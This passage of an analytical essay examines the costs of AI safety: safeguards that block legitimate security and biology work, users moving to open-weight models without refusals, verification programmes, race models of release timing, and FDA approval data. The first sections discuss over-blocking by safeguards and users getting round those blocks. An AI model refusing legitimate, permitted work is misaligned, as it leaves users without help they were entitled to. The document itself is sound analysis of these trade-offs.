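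This is good evidence that safeguards can block urgent, legitimate work. It is weaker evidence that they drive customers away permanently, because the team needed another model for one unusual task. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a second advantage of using GLM-5.2, that no stolen credentials or attack data left the company. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, and adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

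David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, says the refusal delayed Hugging Face's response. Bianco (2026) uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction created when safeguards meant to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the switch took, but reports that its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models, so few other companies could have switched as easily.

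Bianco's main argument is that security teams now have better alternatives. They had good reason to put up with refusals when commercial models were far ahead, but open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so Bianco thinks teams increasingly put up with refusals without getting a better model in return. For Fable 5, thezvi argues the opposite. Anthropic was never going to offer everyone the model without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases was getting it in all of them. Both arguments can be right for different customers. Even with some blocks, Fable 5 is an improvement for a team that would otherwise use Opus, but a security team that can run a comparable model without refusals has a reason to switch.

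Some developers have switched models for at least part of their work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product. It found one with a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. The engineer turned to open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the problem, fixed it and checked the fix. It is hard to block attacks while permitting defence, because a programmer may need to try exploiting a flaw to confirm that it is real or that a repair works.

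Usage data is scarcer. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla was in a good position to know, but gave no figure for how many had moved. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had risen rapidly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. But GLM-5.2 was new, cheap and nearly as good as the leading American models at coding, so it might have risen just as fast if Claude had never blocked a request.

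A better test would compare customers in different fields before and after a change in the safeguards. If blocks drive customers away, Fable 5's use for health and education questions should have grown faster after August 7 than its use for, say, accounting. Anthropic published the drop in fallbacks but not how many customers it won back. It gave its safeguards and data rules a prominent place in the September launch, so it plainly thought the complaints mattered commercially. The public evidence doesn't show whether it lost 0.1% of its customers or 10%.

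### What verified users must provide

Developers mainly answer these complaints by giving wider access to people who can show a legitimate purpose. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that developers should move in this direction rather than abandon their safeguards or apply the same refusals to everyone.

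Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes two such programmes, a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations that do legitimate research. Each loosens safeguards only in the applicant's field.

Applying to the cyber programme also creates safety friction. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 complained that applicants must provide a passport or other identity document, wait several business days for a reply and may be rejected, and that participants must give up exemptions from data retention. The last condition may not apply to every model, since Anthropic says Opus 5 is compatible with zero data retention. The wait matters most in an emergency. Hugging Face's attacker moved through several of the company's internal systems in one weekend, so a company that applied only after discovering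 such an attack would probably get its answer too late.

Verification also doesn't always give access to the newest model. Anthropic's help page says that Opus 5.5 isn't available in the cyber programme, so a verified security team may have to choose between a newer model that blocks more requests and an older one that blocks fewer. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to some US organisations, though Anthropic planned to expand access abroad. Some product teams may not qualify for verification, because the life sciences programme covers an organisation's internal research and development, which suits a drug company better than a start-up that sells a biology tool to hundreds of laboratories.

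Like other one-time burdens, the application is hardest on small firms. But a company that works on security every day may find a week's wait well worth it for a year with fewer interruptions. Verified access is least useful to people who need it only occasionally, such as a web developer who fixes one security flaw a month.

### Reviews inside product organisations

Product teams also create safety work for themselves by reviewing products before launch, and a changing model adds to that work. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards three times between the model's launch and early August, and each change could affect a product even if its own code stayed the same. Fallbacks to another model also complicate testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded a switch to the older Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a tester who didn't check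 the log could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

Research on internal reviews is mostly older and relies on interviews. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with people in industry who worked to make AI products fair, safe and accountable, known as responsible AI. It describes unclear accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and that their results were hard to express in the metrics those companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on, and people who raised concerns often did so at personal risk.

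Both studies show how the pressure to launch can weaken a review. They don't measure how long reviews delay launches, and if the staff had as little influence as they said, the delays may often have been short. The interviewees were the people responsible for raising concerns, and product managers might have described the same reviews as slow or unnecessary.

In PwC's 2025 survey on responsible AI, most of the US executives who responded said it improved returns and efficiency, and most said it improved customer experience and innovation. These are opinions rather than measured effects on sales. Executives who have paid for a review programme have some reason to say it worked, and PwC sells advice on the subject.

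Whether a review is worth its cost depends partly on who buys the product. Suppose a new product will earn $10,000 a month and a review delays it by two weeks. If those sales are lost for good, the review costs about $5,000, plus the reviewers' time. If each business customer brings in $1,000 of profit a year, the team needs five extra customers from the review to make up for the delay within a year. A team that sells to hospitals or banks might manage that with one contract, because such buyers often ask for evidence of security and privacy before they sign. A team that makes a free photo app might not gain any users from the review, but it could reduce the cost by reviewing the product while the programmers are finishing it, so that the launch is delayed only if the review finds a problem.

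## When does competition make firms spend less on safety, and when more?

A team has a reason to cut a safety review short if rivals are likely to take its customers while it delays the launch. But waiting can be better if a rival's product turns out to be dangerous, because the team can learn from the rival's mistake. If customers leave after an accident, a firm can even win business by being safer than its rivals.

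Economists and computer scientists have modelled all of these situations. Their models show which conditions lead to each one, but not how common it is.

### Two developers decide when to release

Formal models of AI races go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In such models, the advantage of finishing first can make unsafe development attractive to each competitor, even though it makes harm more likely. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a race in which developers can also test before release and learn from each other's accidents. In their model, safety costs a developer a period of sales, because testing delays release.

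Two identical developers each have a technology ready. They can release it in the first of two periods, or test it then and decide in the second. Five numbers determine what they do:

- λ is the chance that a developer's technology is unsafe. An unsafe technology always causes an accident in the period of its release.
- L is the developer's liability for the accident. The unit is the profit that a safe technology earns in one period for a developer with the market to itself.
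- β is the chance that testing detects the danger in an unsafe technology. Testing never raises a false alarm.
- ρ is the correlation between the two developers' risks. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe.
- k is the share of the second-period market that a developer keeps if it released first, its technology proved safe and its rival joined later. It is always more than half.

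If both developers release at the same time, each gets half the market, and so half the profit if the technology is safe or half the liability if it is unsafe. A developer that has an accident withdraws its technology, which ends the harm.

The share k represents the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues expect one in AI because user data improves a model, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to leave a product that has adapted to their habits. These reasons don't establish how large the advantage is in practice.

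Suppose there is a 15% chance that the technology is unsafe, the liability is 9, testing is perfect, the risks are fully correlated, and a developer that releases early keeps 90% of the later market. Both periods count equally. A developer that releases immediately has an 85% chance of earning 1 and a 15% chance of paying 9, so it expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. Without a rival, it would test first, because its expected earnings over both periods are 0.85 if it tests and 0.35 if it releases immediately.

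With a rival, each developer's expected profit depends on what both do.

| Developer's choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, and so does its rival | 0 | 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Releases, and so does its rival | −0.5 ÷ 2 = −0.25 | 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 | 0.175 |
| Releases while its rival waits | −0.5 | 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 | 0.265 |
| Waits while its rival releases | 0 | 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 | 0.085 |

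A developer does best by making the same choice it expects its rival to make. If the rival waits, waiting earns the developer 0.425 and releasing earns it 0.265. If the rival releases, releasing earns it 0.175 and waiting earns it 0.085. It is therefore stable for both to wait or for both to release, because neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Both would earn more if they both waited, but fear of being left behind can keep them rushing to release. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the "fear of missing out".

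The size of the liability determines whether such a race is possible. With the other numbers unchanged, the model gives these results:

| Liability | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Below 5.7 | Both release early, which also maximises their combined profit |
| 5.7 to 7.9 | Both release early, though both would earn more by waiting |
| 7.9 to 10.2 | Both release or both wait, depending on what each expects |
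| Above 10.2 | Both wait |

Between 5.7 and 7.9, each developer earns more by breaking a promise to wait, so neither can rely on the other's promise. A promise could be enough between 7.9 and 10.2, where a developer that believes its rival will wait has no reason to rush. Each then mainly needs to convince the other that it will wait.

### Why similar models make a race more likely

Going first is worth more than going second only if both technologies turn out to be safe. Otherwise at least one developer is out of the market, and there is nobody to share it with. When testing is perfect, the gain from going first is

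gain = chance that both are safe × (k − ½)

and rushing is stable if this is more than half the loss that a lone early releaser expects in the first period. In the example, the gain is 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, and half the loss is 0.25.

Suppose an early releaser keeps only 80% of the later market. If the risks are fully correlated, the gain is 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255, so rushing is still barely stable. If the risks are independent, the chance that both technologies are safe falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and the gain falls to 0.217. Rushing is then no longer stable, because a developer whose rival releases early expects 0.272 from waiting and only 0.239 from releasing. Waiting is better partly because the rival may have an accident and leave the developer the whole market.

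Choi and colleagues consider high correlation realistic because developers use similar methods and many AI systems descend from a few models. Such correlation is plausible for a flaw in a common training method, but less so for an accident caused by one company's poor security.

The FOMO result also depends on how the developers divide the liability. When both release, each has half the users and pays for half the harm, so a developer that rushes pays less if its rival also releases. This split is reasonable for harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but harder to justify for a catastrophe that one release could cause. If each developer had to pay the full 9 for an unsafe release, both would expect to lose 0.5 by rushing, and waiting would be better even at 0.085.

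### When developers wait for each other

Competition can also make developers more cautious. Suppose the 15% risk, the liability of 9 and the full correlation stay the same, but testing detects only 75% of dangers and an early releaser keeps 70% of the later market.

| Developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.130 | 0.255 |
| Releases | 0.095 | 0.175 |

Waiting is now better whatever the rival does. If the rival releases first, the developer learns for certain whether its own technology is safe, while the rival bears the risk. Both therefore wait and earn 0.130 each, although each would earn 0.175 if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

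"Insufficient" here means insufficient for the developers' combined profit. The delay helps people who might suffer an accident. Early release has a 15% chance of causing an accident. If both developers wait and test, the chance is about 6.6%, because an accident then happens only if the technology is unsafe and at least one of them misses the danger. Choi and colleagues find that society does best when neither developer releases early, provided that the harm to society is large enough and both periods count equally.

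A rival's release can lead a developer to hurry its own release or to hold back. If the developer learns more from its own tests than it would from the rival's experience, it has little to learn by waiting and may hurry to protect its market share. If it would learn more from the rival's experience, it has a reason to wait.

### The three regimes

To study how risk affects these choices more generally, Choi and colleagues set the liability equal to one period's profit and considered technologies that are more likely than not to be unsafe. As the risk rises, the market moves through three regimes. Their conditions imply these boundaries:

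| Early releaser's later share (k) | Premature release | Too little entry | No distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Risk of 50–55% | 55–73% | Above 73% |
| 80% | Risk of 50–62% | 62–73% | Above 73% |
| 90% | Risk of 50–64% | 64–73% | Above 73% |

At lower risks, the developers mainly want to go first. As the risk rises, letting the rival go first and find out what happens becomes more attractive. Above 73%, neither developer releases early, which is also what they would choose if they coordinated.

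The table simplifies the regimes, since each distortion occurs only for some combinations of testing quality and correlation. The boundaries also depend on the assumption that when two outcomes are stable, the developers settle on the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, FOMO can cause premature release in the middle regime too.

The percentages are high because the liability is so low, so they are not estimates of how dangerous AI has to be. With a liability of 9, as in the earlier examples, immediate release carries an expected loss in the first period at any risk above 10%.

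Better testing doesn't always reduce racing. When tests are poor, early release may be the best way for the developers to learn, so their combined profit is highest if both rush. As tests improve, their combined profit becomes higher if both wait, but each still prefers to rush, which creates a race to the bottom. If tests improve further, each prefers to wait. But when the first-mover advantage is large and the risk is near the bottom of the model's range, better testing only makes a race to the bottom more likely.

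### How much should a developer pay for an accident?

A developer ignores two externalities when it decides whether to release. Consumers gain more from a safe technology than they pay for it, and society may lose more from an accident than the developer has to pay. If C is the consumers' gain and D is the total harm, Choi and colleagues show that a developer without rivals makes the socially best choice when

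L = D ÷ (1 + C)

Suppose the developer and consumers each gain 1 from a release, and an accident does 18 of harm. The formula gives a liability of 9. The developer stands to gain 1 or lose 9, while society as a whole stands to gain 2 or lose 18. The ratio is the same, so the best time to release is the same for both. A developer that had to pay the full 18 could be too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only half of the benefit.

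The formula can set liability too low once there is a rival. It gives a liability of 9 here, but both developers in the first example might still rush at that level. A liability above 10.2 would prevent that. But a high liability can also keep useful products off the market when testing is imperfect. If tests missed a fifth of dangers, a developer without rivals would never release its technology at a liability above about 28. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability can do only so much to prevent a catastrophe.

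Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, and making AI systems less alike. They accept that governments may have few ways to do either and may need to regulate releases directly.

The model covers when developers release a technology, but not how much they spend on making it safer. It also assumes that they can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further damage. Developers can't withdraw open weights after release, so a single accident could do far more damage than the model allows for.

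### What people do in a laboratory race

Real people may not calculate as the developers in these models do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more at once:

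| Own choice | Payment if rival chooses Safe | Payment if rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

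The data supported neither of the study's two main preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of each player's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices.

The payments may explain the first result. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59. A player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that player's chance of a setback would be only 10%, and their expected earnings would be about 99. At every level of risk, the game strongly rewards being slightly less safe than the rival. But if both players always chose Unsafe with that maximum risk, each would expect to earn only 6.8.

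Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player with an otherwise 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that would raise the chance to about 65%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose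 Unsafe, because only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who was sure to lose could therefore collect the higher payment for Unsafe at no risk.

The researchers also simulated a population of players who tend to copy successful strategies. When players copied success reliably, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the experiment best when success only weakly influenced what players did, so the simulation is modest evidence that people reason this way.

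The experiment provides evidence that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another. If developers behave similarly, the first one to cut its testing could do more damage through its rivals' response than through its own product. But every player had a rival, so we can't tell whether competition itself made people less careful. Unsafe choices also didn't endanger anyone outside the race, and harm to outsiders is the main concern with AI.

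### Competition between product teams

Competition's effect on safety spending changes when a firm loses customers after an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its model to several competing product firms. In the paper's example, these firms are travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, which lowers the average cost of serving a customer.

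The developer first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits all its customers. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add its own safety training, using data that suits its business. The agencies then compete for travellers.

An agency with lower costs can sell more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. The safety training is therefore worth more to that agency than to the industry as a whole. With m firms whose products are similar to degree γ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that

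gain to the firm ÷ gain to the industry = (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

With two firms and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.33. With five firms, it rises to 2.33. A saving that adds $1 to the industry's profit then adds $2.33 to the profit of the firm that makes it, while its four rivals lose a total of $1.33. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

More competition doesn't always lead to more safety. With more rivals, each firm sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. In the same example, with the market size and other costs unchanged, a given cost reduction is worth about 32% less to a firm with four rivals than to a firm with one. Each firm still spends more than the industry would like, but less than it would with fewer rivals. If the number of customers keeps growing, the developer eventually has enough reason to do more of the safety training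 itself, and safety rises again.

The developer may spend too little on safety training because it pays the full cost but recovers only part of the gain through fees. If it and the agencies have equal bargaining power, it receives half of the gain when it charges a subscription. When it charges for each unit of text, it receives about 43% in the example with five firms. Together, the agencies might be willing to pay for more safety training, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has already decided how much to do.

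Competition doesn't always reduce spending on safety. If the developer does all the safety training, competition between its customers can push its safety spending above the level that is best for the industry, because each customer will pay for an advantage over firms without the model.

These results depend on product firms paying for accidents. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main measure of welfare doesn't directly count harm to consumers. An agency that gives bad advice about a refund will probably hear from the customer, but a firm whose product helps someone attack a stranger's computer may never hear about it. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. That assumption fits an effort to prevent false legal advice much better than the classifiers that stopped Fable 5 from answering biologists. Competition that rewards firms for reliability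 can also penalize them for safeguards that drive customers away.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A developer and a product team can also leave safety work to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one developer and one product firm that share the revenue from a product. Customers pay more for a safer product. The developer sets an initial level of safety, which the firm can then raise. For each, doubling the amount of safety work quadruples its cost.

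Suppose the developer and the firm split the revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49. Although the product was already safer than that, the developer stops working on safety altogether, because it knows the firm has to reach 0.49 with or without its help.

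| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Product firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, finished product 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety is small in this case, but a weaker rule causes a larger loss. Any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect on the developer, and the firm then does only what the rule demands. A requirement of 0.38 lowers the product's final safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, for every fixed split that gives both sides a share of the revenue, some weak rule lowers the product's safety.

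Everyone is better off in the last row of the table. Each side normally does too little safety work because it pays the full cost but receives only half of the revenue. A rule that binds both sides makes each side's effort certain and raises both profits by a third, so firms in this model could sensibly ask for regulation.

That conclusion holds only if customers can recognise safety and will pay for it. If they paid only for performance, neither side would spend anything on safety without a rule, unless safety work also made performance cheaper to improve. A weak rule then couldn't make the product less safe, and a strict one would only add to the firms' costs.

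In Tsoy's model, a minimum level of safety for the finished product never reduces the developer's own spending on safety, though a very strict minimum may make firms give up the technology. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

The timing of the price negotiation probably matters most. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer and the product team agree on how to split the revenue before the developer does its safety work, so the developer can leave that work to the product team without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, so a developer that has left a lot of the work undone has to accept a lower fee. A weak rule is therefore more likely to backfire where a long contract has already fixed the price than where product teams can renegotiate or leave.

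### Scrutiny of established companies

The models discussed so far assume that all competitors of the same kind face the same pressure. In practice, a well-known company attracts more attention when its AI misbehaves. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines whether this helps newcomers enter the market. Newcomers usually have less data to train on, so they should find it hard to catch up. But they also have fewer users and may not be covered by rules written for the largest models, so they can be less careful without damaging their reputation.

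The paper represents AI models with linear regression, a simple statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of inputs. Each question has a most useful answer and a safest answer, which can differ. Each company decides what share of its training examples teach the useful answer and what share teach the safe one. The established company has to meet a stricter limit on unsafe answers than the newcomer does. The newcomer succeeds if its model is at least as useful as the established company's.

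Suppose the established company must use a tenth of its training examples to teach the safe answer. With enough data, its model will settle a tenth of the way from the most useful answers to the safest ones. More data makes the model more precise but doesn't move it closer to the most useful answers. A newcomer without this requirement can train only for the most useful answers, so it can catch up with a finite amount of data even if its rival has an unlimited supply.

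With settings that Jagadeesan and colleagues based on language model research, the newcomer's task gets relatively easier as the established company's data grows. At first, each tenfold increase in the established company's data means the newcomer also needs ten times as much. Later, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much for each tenfold increase, and eventually it needs no more at all.

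Careful companies can lose customers this way even if customers never object to a safeguard. The effect depends on a conflict between usefulness and safety. The less the two conflict, the less the established company gives up and the more data the newcomer needs. Research that lowers the alignment tax would therefore protect careful companies from less careful newcomers as well as save them money. The result also depends on customers choosing the most useful model. If they preferred a company with a better safety record, the stricter limit could help the established company keep them.

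The newcomer's advantage may not last, because as the newcomer gains users, it is likely to attract the same attention from journalists and regulators as its rival. Jagadeesan and colleagues don't model that change, but they compare newcomers under different limits. The closer the newcomer's limit is to its rival's, the more data it needs to compete. Under equal limits, it could not catch up with a rival whose data was unlimited.

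## Do the first firms to market pay more for safety than those that follow?

In the US, the first firm to sell a new kind of medical device waits longer for approval than the firms that follow it, while the first firm to sell a new kind of drug waits slightly less. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both and records when each firm applied and when it got a decision. This makes the medical industry one of the few where researchers can measure the burden of a safety requirement on the first firm to market.

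### The first device of its kind

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, whose makers applied for FDA approval between 1977 and 2007 and eventually won it. The devices fell into 249 product codes, the narrow categories the FDA uses to sort devices by design and use. In each category, Stern compared the first device with the next one whose maker applied after the first had won approval. This excludes rivals that applied while the first device was still under review and so couldn't have learned from the outcome.

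The first device in a category spent 7.2 months longer under review than later ones. Stern reports this as a 34% increase, but 0.34 is the coefficient from a regression on the logarithm of approval time, which corresponds to an increase of about 40%. The delay was statistically significant only for the first applicant.

A high-risk device cost about $94 million to bring to market, according to an industry survey. Stern estimates that tying up that much money for another 7.2 months would cost at least $6.7 million, about 7% of the total. This delay cost would be lower if the firm had not yet spent all the money when it applied.

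The estimate of lost sales is rougher. Medtronic, the largest device maker, earned 38% of its 2013 revenue from products it had introduced in the previous three years. Stern assumes that a typical device earns the same share of its lifetime revenue in its first three years, so a 7.2-month delay would cost about 8% of that revenue. But a company's mix of new and old products is weak evidence of when any one product earns its revenue, and a delay may only postpone sales.

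Going first could still pay. After approval, the average pioneer had the market to itself for 3.8 years.

The 7.2-month figure also leaves out whatever the pioneer spent on trials before it applied, and the data exclude devices that firms abandoned. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, believed in 2002 that it was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

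A small firm is less able to survive a delay like that. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, small private firms were 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on the definition. With so few firms, none of these gaps was significant at the 5% level. The published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), calls the pattern consistent with higher relative costs for firms that are short of money. But small firms might avoid pioneering anyway, because new kinds of device are harder to develop and sell.

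### Unfamiliar technology or unsettled rules?

A regulator might take longer to review the first device because it doesn't understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what evidence the firm must provide. Stern could separate these explanations because the FDA sometimes creates a new product code for technology it already knows. In 1984 the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses. Years later it put some redesigned versions, including a group with two electrodes in the heart instead of one, under new codes.

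If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the first device under one of these later codes should have passed quickly. Stern sorted 183 cardiovascular devices into eight groups by function, such as pacemakers, stents and heart valves. Being first in a product code still added 5.3 to 7.2 months, and being first in a functional group added nothing further. But with only eight groups, the margin of error is so wide that an extra nine months for new technology would also fit the data.

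The evidence on unsettled rules is more direct. In 2002, the FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent, a tube that holds an artery open and releases medication. It didn't publish its criteria for judging these stents until 2008, after approving four. Stern studied this and three similar cases.

| Device | Average approval time before guidelines | After guidelines |
|---|---|---|
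| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 13.5 months | 8.0 months |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months |
| Catheters for treating heart rhythm | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |

Compared with similar devices that had no guidelines, approval times fell by 6.1 months, or 41%.

Only 15 of the 64 devices came after the guidelines, and two things may exaggerate the effect. The FDA had already reviewed several devices of each kind, so its staff may have become faster with practice. Stern also ended the main sample in 2007 because more recent data would include only the fastest approvals. This comparison may have that problem, since the guidelines date from 2008 to 2010. Even if the true effect were half as large, it would still offset a good part of the pioneer's delay.

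### Why drugs are different

Earlier research had found that the FDA approves the first drug for a disease faster than later ones. Stern found the same pattern in 693 drug approvals.

| | Drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval time | 23.5 months | 18.1 months |
| Average for the first in a category | 19.3 months | 21.5 months |
| Change with each later place in the order | about 2% longer | about 1% shorter |

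The usual explanation is that the regulator gains most from approving the first treatment quickly. Patients with no alternative want it urgently, and groups representing people with cancer or AIDS have successfully pressured the FDA. The advantage is small, though. A 2% change in the average drug's approval time is about two weeks.

The FDA presumably has the same reason to hurry the first device of its kind, but has more to work out. Patients take nearly all drugs in one of a few ways, such as swallowing or injecting them, and firms normally test them in three phases of randomised trials. A drug company therefore knows roughly what its application must contain, even if the drug is new. Surgeons and patients use devices in hundreds of ways, and the law accepts many kinds of trial as evidence. The FDA typically decides on a device only after at least two rounds of questions and answers.

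Being first isn't what makes safety expensive. The first firms to market a new type of drug also face demanding tests, but they apply for approval under rules that the regulator and earlier firms worked out over decades.

### When the rules become lighter

Stern compares firms under the same law. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studies what happened when the FDA relaxed the requirements for some established types of device but not others. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, which costs the firm $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device resembles one already on sale, which costs $24 million and takes ten months. Most makers of Class I devices only have to register their facilities.

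| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | At least doubled | Up about 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| Entry by new firms | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious accidents | No clear change | Down |

The 600% increase was from a low base, with the number of new firms per device type rising from about one every ten years to about seven. It still suggests that the old requirements had kept firms out. The firms with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their device applications by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Firms seem to keep their knowledge of how to get through a review to themselves, so a pioneer that passes its first review may have an advantage in the next one.

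Some of these estimates depend heavily on method. The 32% fall in prices comes from 15 device types that an AI model matched to medical procedures. When human coders did the matching, the fall was about 13%. In an earlier draft, Rogers (2023), the rise in new firms after the move to Class I was 200% instead of 72%. The effects went in the same direction in both drafts.

The most surprising result is that hospitalisations linked to the devices that moved to Class I fell by 61% to 71% relative to comparable devices. Rogers attributes this mainly to liability. A firm that had met the Class II requirements could often use that as a defence when an injured patient sued, and deregulation removed that defence. Safety improved most at large firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. When the FDA deregulated another set of devices in 2015, their makers had already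 lost the defence, and safety didn't measurably change.

The FDA chose device types that it already considered relatively safe, so the same change could have gone badly for other types. The move from Class III to Class II may have increased hospitalisations, though the estimate is too uncertain to tell. Rogers also finds that moving a device to a lower class had better effects on safety when the technology was older. On average, the estimated effect changed from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for devices leaving Class III and 63 years for those leaving Class II. These ages come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, so they are at best a rough guide. They are consistent with the idea that strict review is most valuable while people are still discovering how a product fails.

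### What the extra testing buys

A pioneer's safety spending can also bring in customers. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares coronary stents in the United States and the European Union from 2004 to 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, usually from a large randomised trial. The EU required evidence of safety and basic performance, which a firm could often provide with a small trial.

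| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market at one time | 11 | 39 |
| Patients in trials before release (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total length of trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |

New stents reached European doctors an average of 10 months before they reached American doctors, and 81% of the products sold in Europe never reached the United States. European doctors could also read the results of US trials, so Grennan and Town could compare stents already on sale in Europe that were in US trials with those that were not.

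Stents in US trials and those outside them were about equally unpredictable when they entered the market. Over the next two years, use of the stents in trials rose about 2.7-fold relative to the number of patients who had a heart scan but got no stent, while use of the others rose about 1.6-fold. Differences in popularity among the stents in trials also shrank by more than half, as one would expect if doctors were learning how good each one was.

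Makers put their more promising stents into US trials, which could explain some of the difference in growth. But the same stents didn't show this growth when they later went on sale in the United States, where the trial results were available from the start. That makes better marketing or slow initial uptake a less likely explanation.

Testing can also lose a firm its customers. Johnson & Johnson bought a stent called CoStar because of promising early results. The large US trial, which the company paid for, helped patients by showing that CoStar was less effective than existing stents, but the stent's European market share collapsed.

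Grennan and Town found almost no evidence that European doctors learned from using the stents, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened afterwards. In Choi and colleagues' model, some developers wait to learn from a pioneer's accidents. A rival that did this in the stent market would have learned little without a trial.

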